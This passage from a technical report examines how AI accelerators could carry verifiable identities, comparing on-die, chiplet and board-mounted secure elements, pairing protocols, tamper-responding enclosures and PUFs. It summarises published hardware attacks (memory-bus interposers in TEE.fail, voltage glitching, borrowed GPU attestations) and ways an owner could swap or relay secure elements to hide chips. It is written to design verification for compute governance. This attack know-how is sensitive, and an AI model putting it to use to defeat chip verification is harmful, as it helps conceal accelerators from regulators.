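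Rewritable memory is much harder to get. A secure element needs it to replace a compromised key, or to keep its count of the accelerator's operations when someone cuts the power. Small chips traditionally use flash memory on the same die. Yole Group's *With early adopters such as STMicroelectronics and NXP, emerging NVMs reaffirm their* reports an industry consensus that on-die flash may end at 28 or 22 nanometers for economic reasons. At 28 nanometers, a chip with flash already needs around 40 masks, and the number rises as processes get smaller.

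Foundries are developing two replacements, MRAM, which stores bits magnetically, and RRAM, which stores them as changes in electrical resistance. Both lag several generations behind the processes that accelerators use. TSMC qualified MRAM at 16 nanometers for cars and RRAM at 12 nanometers for consumer products in 2025, the same year it began volume production of 2-nanometer logic. TSMC's annual report for 2024 lists 6-nanometer RRAM and 5-nanometer MRAM as still in development. Samsung is somewhat further ahead. It has finished developing an 8-nanometer MRAM process, according to MRAM-Info's *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*, and its roadmap schedules a 5-nanometer version for 2027.

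Without rewritable memory on the die, a designer can store encrypted data in a separate flash chip. Ciani and colleagues did this with OpenTitan's code, which their version loads from outside the die each time it starts. Encryption stops the owner from reading or altering the data, but not from restoring an old copy. An owner could save the flash chip's contents in January and restore them in June, and the accelerator would appear to have done no work in between. To detect this, the die would need to store a changing number itself, which requires the rewritable memory it lacks.

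Write-once memory can also serve as a tally. If the chip permanently set one bit for each hour of work, 163,840 bits would last more than 18 years. Petrie proposes a similar method for counting licenses and calculates that 2,000 bits are enough for one license a day over five years. However, setting these bits takes a high voltage, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable its source, so the chip would have to check that each bit had changed before continuing.

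A separate part avoids the problem because its maker can choose an older process. The Infineon TPM has 51 kilobytes of nonvolatile memory, and the Microchip part has two counters that only go up.

### Who pays for a mistake?

A trustworthy secure element takes a great deal of work to build. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes seven years of development, more than 275 contributors and over 40,000 nightly tests. Bryankel explains that Caliptra's developers had outside firms check parts of the design mathematically. The developers also publish their test results with each release.

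A chipmaker can reuse either design without repeating all that work, but it still has to fit the block into its own chip. Ciani and colleagues had to add a message channel between OpenTitan and the main processor, change the startup code, and build substitutes for parts that might not be available on a given manufacturing process. A chipmaker has to redo some of this whenever it moves to a new process, while the maker of a separate part can sell the same chip for several generations of accelerators.

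The biggest risk is a flaw that nobody finds until the silicon is finished. Firmware updates can work around some flaws, but they can't change a chip's wiring or the startup code in its permanent memory. If the chipmaker finds the flaw before launch, it can order new masks and delay the product. For a company that plans to sell a million accelerators a year at $30,000 each, a one-week delay postpones about $577 million in sales. The silicon for a year's worth of secure elements costs $490,000, at 49 cents per chip. A sensible chipmaker would worry far more about the delay than about the area, which may explain why it would hesitate to add an unfamiliar block at an outsider's request.

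If the flaw emerges after the chips are in use, the gap is even wider. Four million replacement TPMs would cost under $10 million, while the same number of H100s would cost $120 billion. Technicians would still have to remove the old parts and solder in the new ones, and someone would have to make sure each new identity was assigned to the right accelerator.

### Certificates for the chip, not the system

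Buyers of a separate part can get independent assurance along with it. Laboratories test security products under Common Criteria, an international standard with seven levels, of which EAL 7 is the most demanding. According to NXP's *EdgeLock SE050*, one version of that chip has a certificate at EAL 6+. Another also meets the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard, with level 4, the highest, for the hardware's physical security. (The government has since introduced a successor, FIPS 140-3.)

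The open on-die designs have had serious reviews, but of a different kind. In August and September 2023, the security company NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft under a review program for data-center hardware. It reviewed a design that chipmakers would later build into many different chips. Resistance to physical attacks also depends on the finished silicon, including the process and the layout around the block. A chipmaker that wanted the equivalent of NXP's certificate would probably have to pay for new laboratory tests of each accelerator die design.

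Such tests are possible with an open design. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the German institute attacked engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan before they were used in servers. These were separate chips, so a similar block on an accelerator's die could behave differently.

An external secure element's certificate covers only the element, not the wires on the board, so a verifier can't tell from it which accelerator is at the other end.

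### Years for a die, months for a board

A change to an accelerator's die probably takes more than two years to reach customers. Adding a small chip to the circuit board might take a few months, if a suitable part exists and the board has room for it. Both estimates are rough and depend on how far along the product is when someone asks for the change.

We can check the first estimate against OpenTitan's published history. The project froze the design of Earl Grey, its standalone chip, in June 2023 and sent it to the foundry that November. Working samples followed in February 2024, production began in February 2025, and laptops with the chip went on sale in March 2026. That is 20 months from frozen design to production and 33 months to the first product, on top of more than three years of earlier development. Darjeeling, the version for use inside larger chips, went to the foundry only in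 October 2025, nearly two years after Earl Grey.

OpenTitan was the first project of its kind, so a company that reuses a tested block could move faster than OpenTitan did. But an accelerator is far more complicated than a security chip, and its release date depends on more than the secure element. Nvidia plans to release Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. If Nvidia froze the design of a new secure element in December 2026 and matched OpenTitan's pace, production would start in August 2028. An element that isn't already in Feynman's design could easily miss that generation.

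Separate parts can be delayed too. When Microchip's page gave its September prices, some versions could ship within days, but others would not ship until February 2027. DigiKey had more than 18,000 of one version of the SE050 in stock, but it gives a manufacturer's lead time of 16 weeks, so a company that needed a million would have to order well ahead.

The fastest option is to use the security hardware already in the accelerator. Petrie's earlier off-switch proposal relied on new firmware for existing hardware for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to identity. Each H100 and B200 already has a certified key, so new software could start a register of these chips without any change to the silicon. The register would inherit any weaknesses in that hardware.

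### One element in three forms

In 2026, the German research organization Fraunhofer brought out a secure element based on OpenTitan and manufactured in Dresden on a 22-nanometer process. Fraunhofer IIS's product sheet, *RISC-V Secure Element*, lists it as a packaged chip, as a block for larger chips and as a chiplet, a bare die that shares a package with other dies. It has 2 megabytes of MRAM, 4 kilobytes of eFuses and 256 kilobytes of SRAM, and it supports quantum-resistant signatures and DICE, a method of deriving a new key for each layer of firmware.

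The product sheet gives no price or area. Ciani and colleagues used the same starting design and the same foundry's 22-nanometer process, so their 1.7 mm² is a reasonable reference point. Fraunhofer's version may well be larger because it has far more memory.

It also has less of a track record than NXP's chip. The sheet calls it "certifiable" at EAL 4+, so it doesn't have the certificate yet. *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant*, Fraunhofer IIS's launch announcement, says that laboratory tests of the chip's resistance to physical attacks are still to come. Fraunhofer can produce customized versions in small quantities, which large chipmakers find uneconomical. That might suit a group of governments that wanted a few hundred thousand elements to their own specification.

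An AI accelerator maker could use two of the three forms without moving the secure element to a new process. The other form, the block that Fraunhofer sells, is a finished layout for a 22-nanometer process, so a chipmaker can't place it directly on a 3-nanometer die. The chipmaker would have to lay out the open design again and find a substitute for the MRAM, and would lose most of the benefit of tests on the original chip.

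A chiplet is the middle option. Accelerators already combine several dies in one package, and adding a small one lets the secure element keep its older process and rewritable memory. An owner would have to open the package to reach the connections, instead of probing wires on the board. Like a separate part, the chiplet could have an open layout.

None of the suppliers here publishes a price for this option. The bare die should cost about as much as an ordinary secure element or less, because it needs no separate package, but assembly could cost more than the die. If attaching the chiplet ruined one package in 1,000, and each package contained $5,000 worth of parts, the average loss would be $5 per accelerator, which is more than the list price of a TPM. Heat is another problem, because the small die would sit next to a processor that draws hundreds of watts. The Microchip, Infineon and STMicroelectronics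 parts have maximum operating temperatures between 70 and 100 °C.

Adding a secure element as a chiplet would probably take longer than adding one to the board but less time than building one into the accelerator's die. If the die had a spare connection for the chiplet, the manufacturer could redesign the package without changing the die. If the accelerator also had to authenticate the chiplet, the die would need its own key and suitable circuits. Unless it already had them, the manufacturer would have to redesign the die, and the project would take as long as the on-die option.

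The table below labels each figure as measured (taken from a finished design or a dated record), quoted (stated by a seller or engineer), or estimated (based on assumptions).

| Option | Item | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-die | One license-checking block (Petrie) | Under 40,000 transistors, 0.00005% of an H100 | Estimated |
| On-die | 10,000 such blocks | 0.5% of an H100, about 4 mm² | Estimated |
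| On-die | OpenTitan at 22 nm (Ciani and colleagues) | 1.7 mm² | Measured (layout) |
| On-die | Caliptra 2.1 logic (Bryankel) | 1,640,145 gates | Measured (gate count) |
| On-die | Caliptra 2.1 with 256 kB of SRAM, at the H100's density | About 0.2 mm² | Estimated |
| On-die | Early Caliptra, 7 nm class (SemiAnalysis) | Well under 1 mm² | Quoted |
| On-die | Silicon cost of 0.2 to 1.7 mm² | $0.06 to $0.49 | Estimated |
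| On-die | Time for a die change | More than two years | Estimated |
| In-package | Price and area of a chiplet | None published | – |
| In-package | Loss from failed assembly | $5 per accelerator | Estimated |
| Separate | Area of an authentication chip (Best) | About 2.5 mm² | Quoted |
| Separate | Simple secure element, 5,000 or more (Microchip) | $0.49 to $0.81 | Quoted |
| Separate | TPM, 500 to 1,000 (STMicroelectronics, DigiKey) | $2.27 to $2.39 | Quoted |
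| Separate | NXP SE050, 3,000 (DigiKey) | €2.13 | Quoted |
| Separate | Manufacturer's lead time, SE050 (DigiKey) | 16 weeks | Quoted |
| Separate | New chip, frozen design to first product (OpenTitan) | 33 months | Measured (dates) |
| Separate | Time for a board change with an existing part | A few months | Estimated |

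## What happens if a separate secure element is swapped or moved?

A separate secure element can prove only its own identity. The manufacturer may also certify that the element belongs to a particular accelerator, but that certificate reflects only how the board was originally assembled. The two chips are connected only by solder and copper tracks, which the owner can cut and remake. An on-die element can't be separated from its accelerator this way.

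### Moved, replaced or left behind

An owner who wants to use accelerator 4711 for a secret project can take the secure element off that accelerator's board and solder it next to an older or unregistered accelerator. The verifier's challenge-response check still succeeds, so the verifier records 4711 as present when a different chip is in its place.

Replacing the secure element gives the accelerator a new identity. Anyone can buy a secure element for a few dollars, and many come with a certificate from the element's manufacturer. If a chip registry accepted any genuine element, an owner could register one accelerator five times, or get a new identity for one that inspectors had listed as stolen. A stricter registry would accept only elements installed by the accelerator's manufacturer, so the owner would need one from a broken or discarded board.

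A smuggler would gain the most by sending the accelerator abroad and leaving its element at the approved site, on a cheap substitute board that supplies power and a network connection. Elements from 1,000 accelerators would fit on a desk and could answer nonces for years.

The alleged Super Micro scheme used stickers in a similar way on non-working replicas. A cryptographic check would have exposed the replicas, unless they had contained the real servers' secure elements.

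Taking boards apart in large numbers is realistic. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for AI data centers.

### Pairing the two chips

The usual remedy is pairing, in which the two chips authenticate each other by answering fresh challenges.

Suppose the accelerator has a key pair (*sk*<sub>A</sub>, *pk*<sub>A</sub>) and the element has another (*sk*<sub>E</sub>, *pk*<sub>E</sub>). In the factory, each chip permanently stores the other's public key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate that lists both. A check then works as follows:

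1. The verifier sends a nonce *c* to the element, which passes it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator computes *t* = Sign(*sk*<sub>A</sub>, *H*(*c* ‖ *pk*<sub>E</sub>)).
3. The element checks *t* with the stored *pk*<sub>A</sub>. If it is valid, the element computes *s* = Sign(*sk*<sub>E</sub>, *H*(*c* ‖ *t*)) and returns both signatures.
4. The verifier checks both signatures against the certificate.

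A secure element gets no valid *t* if it is moved to the wrong board or removed and left unconnected. The accelerator can also check the element by sending it a nonce of its own and stopping work unless the element answers correctly.

| What the owner does | No pairing | Element checks accelerator | Accelerator checks element |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves the element to another board | It signs for the wrong accelerator | It doesn't sign | The original accelerator stops working |
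| Replaces the element | The accelerator gets a new identity | The new element doesn't sign, unless the owner can pair it | The accelerator stops working |
| Leaves the element behind | It keeps answering | It stops answering | The accelerator doesn't work elsewhere |

The two checks need different hardware. The accelerator can check the element with only a public key, a source of nonces and a circuit that verifies signatures. Petrie proposes off-switch circuit blocks that would check licenses in much the same way. But the accelerator needs a secret to prove to the element that it is present. Without one, a small computer on the substitute board could send the element the same messages.

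This pairing brings back part of the cost of an on-die element, because the accelerator has to store a key, sign with it and keep the owner from reading it. An owner who extracted *sk*<sub>A</sub> could put it in a one-dollar microcontroller, connect that to the genuine element and send the accelerator abroad. The element's tamper resistance would not prevent this, because the pairing also depends on the accelerator keeping its key secret.

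A shared secret key *K* would be cheaper. The accelerator would answer with a hash of *K* and the nonce, so it would need 256 bits of write-once memory and a hash circuit but no signature circuit. The verifier would have to rely on the element to check this answer. Someone would also have to put the same secret into both chips, and a factory machine might keep a copy. Either version would require redesigning a die that has no key.

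If an accelerator already has its own key, as an H100 does, the verifier can use that key to identify the chip and doesn't need a separate element to do so. A separate element could still be useful because it has rewritable memory for counters, and because a company or government other than the accelerator's manufacturer could make and certify it.

Pairing also makes repairs harder. Suppose accelerators stop working without their elements, and one element in 1,000 fails each year. An owner of 100,000 accelerators would then lose 100 otherwise working ones a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. The manufacturer could let technicians pair new elements, but then anyone with the technicians' credentials could make the swaps that pairing is meant to prevent. Requiring an inspector to watch each new pairing would be safer but slower.

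Pairing also doesn't prove that the chips are close together. An owner could leave the element at the approved site and relay its messages to the accelerator over the internet. Both chips would still respond correctly, so they would also have to measure response times to detect the relay.

### Two chips with one fingerprint

The two chips could also get a shared secret without a machine writing it into both. *Self-Programmable Twin PUFs Via Photovoltaic Energy Harvesting During The Pre-Wafer-Dicing Stage* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a way to give two neighboring chips the same random fingerprint before the foundry cuts them apart.

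MIT researchers placed transistors along the edges of two adjacent dies and connected them with metal. When they shone an LED on the wafer, photodiodes on the chips turned the light into electricity, which put a high voltage on the transistors until the thin insulating layer in one of them broke down. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which transistor fails first. According to Tidwell (2026), in *MIT Pioneers Two-Chip Authentication to Secure Cryptographic Schemes*, each breakdown involves four transistors across the two chips, wired so that the outcome on one chip is the opposite of the outcome on the other. Cutting the wafer between the dies leaves each with a matching record. MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* compares this to tearing a sheet of paper in half.

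The prototype used a 65-nanometer process and had 1,024 cells per chip. Twin chips matched in 98.4% of cells on average, so they differed in about 16. Chips that weren't twins differed in about half their cells, or roughly 512. The native bit-error rate, which is how often a cell's reading changes between measurements, was 0.4%.

Two chips could easily recognize each other by comparing whole fingerprints, but anyone watching the wires would then learn the fingerprint. To keep it secret, they have to turn it into a key, and a key has to match exactly. If mismatches are independent, the chance that 256 cells all agree is only

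0.984<sup>256</sup> ≈ 1.6%

The chips therefore need error correction, as ordinary PUFs do. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) describes a protocol for a different kind of twin, made from optical materials. The two devices exchange enough information to correct their mismatches, then compress the result so that an eavesdropper who saw the exchange learns almost nothing about the final key. According to the paper, the approach could in principle work for other twins, including carbon nanotube twins made by another group.

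MIT's method doesn't suit a secure element and an accelerator made on different processes, because the paired chips have to be neighbors on one wafer. Making the element on the accelerator's 3- or 4-nanometer wafer would mean giving up the older process and rewritable memory that are the main reasons to make it separately. MIT News says the method is intended for pairs of devices that nobody needs to interchange, such as a sensor pill and the patch that receives its signals. One of the researchers calls the work "a preliminary trial".

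The method might fit an accelerator such as the B200, whose two computing dies could come from the same wafer. But it can only use pairs in which both twins work. If 80% of dies worked and faults were independent, both dies would work in 64% of pairs, and a fifth of the good dies would have no working twin. Nobody has published a test of the method on a process as advanced as the B200's.

### Where Nvidia and Google keep the identity

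Some Nvidia boards have a separate security chip, but the GPU's identity doesn't depend on it because the identity key is stored in the GPU's own fuses. Gu and colleagues cite a forum post by an Nvidia engineer on the order in which an H100's security processors start. The first is a Microchip controller, the CEC1736, "if present". It serves as an external root of trust and checks the firmware of the FSP, one of the GPU's internal processors. The FSP's own permanent startup code then checks the same firmware again.

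This division limits what an owner gains by tampering with the Microchip part. Removing it might bypass one of the two firmware checks, but the GPU's startup code would still do the other. Moving it to another board wouldn't transfer the GPU's identity. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can unplug a GPU and attach it elsewhere, in which case the key moves with the GPU. Inspectors who want to identify a GPU should therefore query the GPU itself, not the controller beside it.

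Google's separate Titan chip provides an identity for the whole server but not for the accelerators inside it. Google's *Titan hardware chip* explains that Titan sits between a processor and the flash memory that holds its startup firmware. When the power comes on, Titan checks the firmware before letting the processor start. Titan generates a secret during manufacturing, and Google stores the matching public key in a database. When a machine joins the network, Google can check that it contains a Titan whose key is in that database.

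Titan can protect a server's CPU, a management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. Whichever chip it protects, Titan's control over startup doesn't by itself let that chip authenticate Titan, so a hostile owner might replace Titan with a circuit that supplies firmware and lets the chip start. Google acknowledges that standard connections to separate security chips can be vulnerable to interposers, which are devices an attacker inserts in the wiring. It says its newer designs address this with roots of trust inside the processor.

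In its Titanium security architecture, Google follows the principle that "the perimeter is the silicon package" and distrusts every circuit board, connector and cable outside it. Caliptra, the open on-die design, gives each package its own ID. Google's main physical threat is a dishonest employee with a legitimate reason to repair servers. A hostile owner has the same access and no supervisor, which makes the case for an ID inside the package even stronger.

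### Sealing both parts in one box

If the accelerator has no secret of its own, the manufacturer can try to make it physically inseparable from the secure element. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes FlexHEG, a system that encloses the accelerator, its memory and a separate security processor in one tamper-responding box. If someone tries to open the box, a detection circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs claims. The circuit works independently of the security processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

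Wiping the key stops an owner from leaving a working element behind, but the owner still gets a working accelerator with no identity. The verifier would notice only that 4711 had stopped responding. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any device that stops sending it.

FlexHEG can also destroy the accelerator. One option is to use capacitors to send a damaging voltage through the chip. Manufacturers could add these capacitors to existing designs. Another option is to spread thousands or millions of antifuses across the die. These elements start disconnected and connect permanently under high voltage. Connecting them would ruin the chip, but the chipmaker has to include them in the die design. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive powder that burns through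 the chip when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

The box can have a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, with circuits that detect an intrusion by measuring changes in resistance or capacitance. A battery keeps the circuits running when the power is off. When *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* came out in 2025, companies were selling four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, and nobody had publicly broken them. Even so, according to the report, state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and the cost per device is hard to estimate.

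Another detector uses radio waves, whose reflections inside a metal case change when someone inserts an object. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tested this in a running server and reliably detected needles 1 millimeter thick pushed 40 millimeters into the case. The test lasted ten days, so it doesn't show how often false alarms would occur over years of use.

An enclosure also has to be in place before the owner gets the accelerator. Someone who diverted bare accelerators from the factory could use them without any security processor, whereas an on-die element is printed with the same masks as the accelerator, so every accelerator has one. An enclosure ties the element to its accelerator, but not to the larger machine around them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says it is very difficult to verify that a military couldn't swap the whole device out of a weapon during a conflict.

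### Heat, repairs and false alarms

The box has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a B200 without creating a way in. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the box surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

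Repairs are a problem because nobody should open the box once it is sealed. Larger boxes are easier to design, since they can match a standard server tray or rack, but they contain more parts that can fail. Suppose each accelerator has a 0.45% chance of failing in a year, the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one fleet. The chance that a box of *n* accelerators has at least one failure is

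1 − 0.9955<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that at least one accelerator fails in the first year is 0.45% for one accelerator, 3.5% for eight and 28% for a rack of 72. With two spares sealed in, fewer than 0.5% of racks would drop below 72 working accelerators in the first year, though about 23% would within five years. These figures leave out failed cables, pumps and power supplies. Spares work better in some networks than in others. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the GPUs connect through central switches, so the system can route around a dead one fairly easily. Google's TPUs connect in a grid, where a single failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

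False alarms could cost more than failures. If each of 100,000 enclosures raised one false alarm per century, the owner would have about 1,000 a year. At $30,000 per accelerator, destroying the chip each time would waste $30 million a year. If an alarm only wiped the keys, an inspector would have to visit, examine the accelerator and give it a new identity, and the alarm could still interrupt a training run that used thousands of other accelerators.

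Tamper-evident boxes, which only show signs of an attack, avoid much of this cost because they don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Inspectors can combine them with seals and cameras. These boxes are enough if inspectors see the accelerators regularly and some delay in discovering a swap is acceptable under the agreement.

### An enclosure that is its own key

Batteries wear out and shorten an enclosure's life, so researchers have built battery-free enclosures that are themselves PUFs. The key comes from random differences in the enclosure's wiring, so drilling through the wall changes the key even when the power is off. At the next startup, the device can't decrypt its other secrets.

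*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes two such designs, using measurements from 50 envelopes and 115 flat covers. The envelope is a flexible sheet of 18.5 by 9 centimeters that wraps around a circuit board's case. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 0.1 millimeters wide. The electrodes form small capacitors where they cross, and the device compares these to get 128 values, which together contain an estimated maximum of 560 bits of randomness. A 0.3-millimeter drill hole destroys two electrodes and removes 80 of those bits.

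Heat also changes the readings. Capacitance values in the covers had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads, and measurement noise was only 1.7 femtofarads. But warming a cover from 20 to 60 °C shifted some values by as much as 20 femtofarads. Error correction has to cancel such shifts so that the device still gets its key when it is warm. If it corrects too much, it also cancels the changes caused by drilling, and the attack goes unnoticed.

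Garb and colleagues designed an error-correcting code to do only the first. In simulations, it recovered a secret with 306 bits of randomness under normal conditions, while an attacker who had drilled through the cover still had to guess 100 bits, or about 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities.

None of these tests involved anything like an accelerator. The envelope is about 0.3 millimeters thick and uses polyimide, a plastic that conducts heat poorly, as its insulator. If half the thickness were polyimide, conducting an H100's 700 watts through the area above the die would require a temperature difference of roughly 1,000 °C. So the envelope would have to enclose the cooler as well, and its temperature would vary with the accelerator's workload.

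An enclosure PUF also can't permanently disable an accelerator by itself. It could encrypt firmware the accelerator needs, so that opening the box would make the firmware unreadable. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an attacker who obtained one readable copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every device.

### Swapping dies inside a package

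Putting the secure element in the accelerator's package as a chiplet makes it harder to reach, but it can still be swapped. Deric and Holcomb, in *Know Time to Die*, propose that a trusted die identify a neighboring die by timing the signals that arrive from it. The delays depend on random variations in both dies and in the interposer, the layer of wiring that connects them.

The neighboring die sends a known pattern along many wires. The receiving die shifts its clock in small steps until it misreads a rising signal half the time, and the size of the shift gives the wire's delay. It subtracts one wire's delay from that of an adjacent wire, because most changes in voltage or temperature affect both. The receiving die stores these differences at enrollment and measures them again at later checks.

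The researchers tested this on 20 reprogrammable chips, most rented through Amazon's cloud, each with several dies on an interposer. They measured 288 wires, which gave 144 differences per chip, and added up how much these differences changed between two measurements. In 10,000 comparisons of a chip with itself, the total never exceeded 124 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In 10,000 comparisons between different chips, it was never below 686 picoseconds. A threshold of 400 picoseconds would have classified every comparison correctly.

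Those comparisons involved different packages, so the sending die, the interposer and the receiving die all differed. An attacker who replaced only the sending die could cause a smaller change. Heating a chip by about 25 °C raised its average delay by 3.7%, and without a correction, some comparisons of the chip with itself came close to the range for different chips. A simple adjustment for each wire's sensitivity to heat nearly eliminated this problem.

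Deric and Holcomb also estimate that touching a wire with a fine probe would slow its signal by about 4%. That should be detectable, but they didn't test it. To get past the check, an attacker would have to build a replacement die that matched the original delays to within picoseconds, without access to the measurements inside the receiving die.

For a secure element in the same package, this method has an advantage over cryptographic pairing because the accelerator doesn't need a secret. It only has to send a known pattern over wires whose delays the element can measure. The chipmaker would still have to connect the element to those wires and let it control its receiving clock. Deric and Holcomb expect the method to transfer with little effort because common connections between dies already include adjustable clocks. However, they could test it only on chips whose maker lets users control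 those clocks.

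## Can a chip's key be stolen or its signature borrowed?

An owner can't move an on-die secure element to another board, but there are still two ways to fake a chip's identity. The owner could extract the private key and then sign with it on any computer, without the chip. Or a genuine chip somewhere else could sign on another machine's behalf, which doesn't require breaking into the chip but does require it to be running and connected for every signature.

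In 2025, one group of researchers did both. They stole keys from Intel processors and borrowed a signature from an Nvidia GPU.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of server CPUs with an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory modules and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy.

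The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, and the researchers recovered secret keys from these repetitions.

On fully updated Intel servers with Intel's trusted status, the researchers obtained the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign a machine's attestations. With it, they could produce valid attestations for software that had no TEE protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key the processor uses for its own attestations.

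*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel's TEEs hold their attestation key in main memory, on separate modules outside the processor. A chip designer who wants the benefit of an on-die key therefore has to keep the key on the die both in storage and in use.

The researchers also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing without extracting the GPU's fused identity key. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The checks still passed, even though their workloads ran without TEE protection.

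The link between the CPU and the GPU failed. In Nvidia's design, software in a confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's report, and a remote customer trusts that software because the CPU attests to it. Anyone who can forge the CPU's attestation can substitute other software that presents a report from any genuine GPU. The GPU's signature is valid and its certificates lead back to Nvidia, but that GPU isn't doing the customer's work.

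Intel (2026) says its Trust Authority can check both chips in one workflow, but two valid reports don't prove that the chips are in the same server.

### Out of scope

Intel says in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In a notice about two earlier interposer attacks, Intel explains that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access. It didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can fix the encryption in existing CPUs.

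AMD takes the same position and offers no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies also exclude microscope probing and fault injection (deliberately causing errors in a chip), according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025).

Intel advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says that owners can show which machines they control. This advice is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the owner, because the owner controls the building.

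Some forgeries don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. Someone who controlled a server's startup firmware, as a cloud company does, could forge AMD attestation reports. The attack undermined the memory protections that attestation depends on, required no stolen key, and worked every time. AMD responded with firmware updates for three generations of processors.

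### Has anyone extracted a GPU's identity key?

There seems to be no published case of anyone reading the identity key of an Nvidia data-center GPU. The closest results involve other secrets or older chips.

TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher known as Kate wrote to locked fuses on the GA100, the die in Nvidia's A100 accelerator, by disturbing the chip's power supply. This turned cut-down mining cards into something close to a full A100 and took between one and 48 hours per card. Her circuit board used an $8 microcontroller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*.

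Neither article mentions an identity key, and the A100 predates Nvidia's on-die root of trust. Being able to write fuses also doesn't let an owner copy one chip's identity onto another. Because nobody can reset a fuse, every bit already set in the second chip's key would have to be set in the first chip's key too. For two random 256-bit keys, the chance of this is

(3/4)<sup>256</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−32</sup>

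The threat to locks is more serious. Kate found that the owner of a GA100 can remove some restrictions by burning more fuses. If a chip relied on such a fuse to disable a test mode that could read its key, the owner might be able to re-enable that mode.

TechRadar also mentions a June 2026 paper in which Jon Pry of Arizona State defeated one of the software protections in the security coprocessor of an Nvidia GPU from the A100's generation. Gu and colleagues think that only SEC2, the H100's security coprocessor, can read that chip's identity key, so an attack on it could be a step toward obtaining the key.

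*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack that extracted secrets from inside the die of the Tegra X2, an Nvidia system-on-chip. The researchers used "cheap and readily available equipment" to obtain the chip's permanent startup code and the keys that decrypt the firmware loaded after it. Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that the weakness affected this chip and earlier ones. The keys protected firmware and didn't identify individual chips.

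Keys in a GPU's ordinary memory are easier to reach. In *GPUBreach* (2026), a malicious program read the private keys of another program on the same desktop or workstation GPU, succeeding in 44 of 1,000 attempts. A fused identity key shouldn't be in that memory, but Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system copies its signing key there.

### One stolen key or 10,000?

Giving every chip its own key is supposed to limit what a thief gains from stealing one key. *Tamper Resistance* compares pay-TV smart cards, which often shared one secret key, with bank cards. Pirates who broke a single pay-TV card could make many counterfeits, while a thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from that card's account.

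A key stolen from one accelerator should let an attacker impersonate only that accelerator, but if the verifier checks only that the certificate is genuine, the attacker can use the key to pass off other hardware as genuine. Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate still ties a stolen attestation key to the chip it came from. A verifier who expects chip 4711 should therefore reject a valid signature made with chip 5203's key. Many customers of cloud TEEs don't check which chip they are using, because they will accept any genuine machine.

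Suppose a company registers 10,000 accelerators at an approved data center, then moves them all to a hidden one. The verifier keeps sending challenges to the approved site.

- If the verifier accepts any genuine certificate, the company can extract one key, copy it to an ordinary computer and answer all 10,000 challenges with it.
- If each registered chip has to answer separately and the verifier notices duplicates, the company needs about 10,000 keys.

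The second number is approximate because the company could report some chips as broken. At a failure rate of 0.45%, 45 reported failures a year would look normal.

If extracting a key cost $5,000 (an illustrative figure), the company would pay $5,000 for the one key in the first case and $50 million for the 10,000 keys in the second. The accelerators are worth $300 million at $30,000 each, so a government might still consider $50 million worth paying. But the extraction would have to leave the chips working, because the company needs the keys of the same accelerators it wants to use in secret.

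Frequent challenges make the theft harder to conceal. If extracting a key took a chip offline for a week and the verifier sent a challenge every day, the chip would miss several. The company could claim that the missing chips were ordinary failures, but at 45 a year it would need 222 years to extract every chip's key. It would do better to extract the keys before the chips' first challenge. Verifiers therefore also need to protect accelerators between the factory and the data center, for example with sealed crates.

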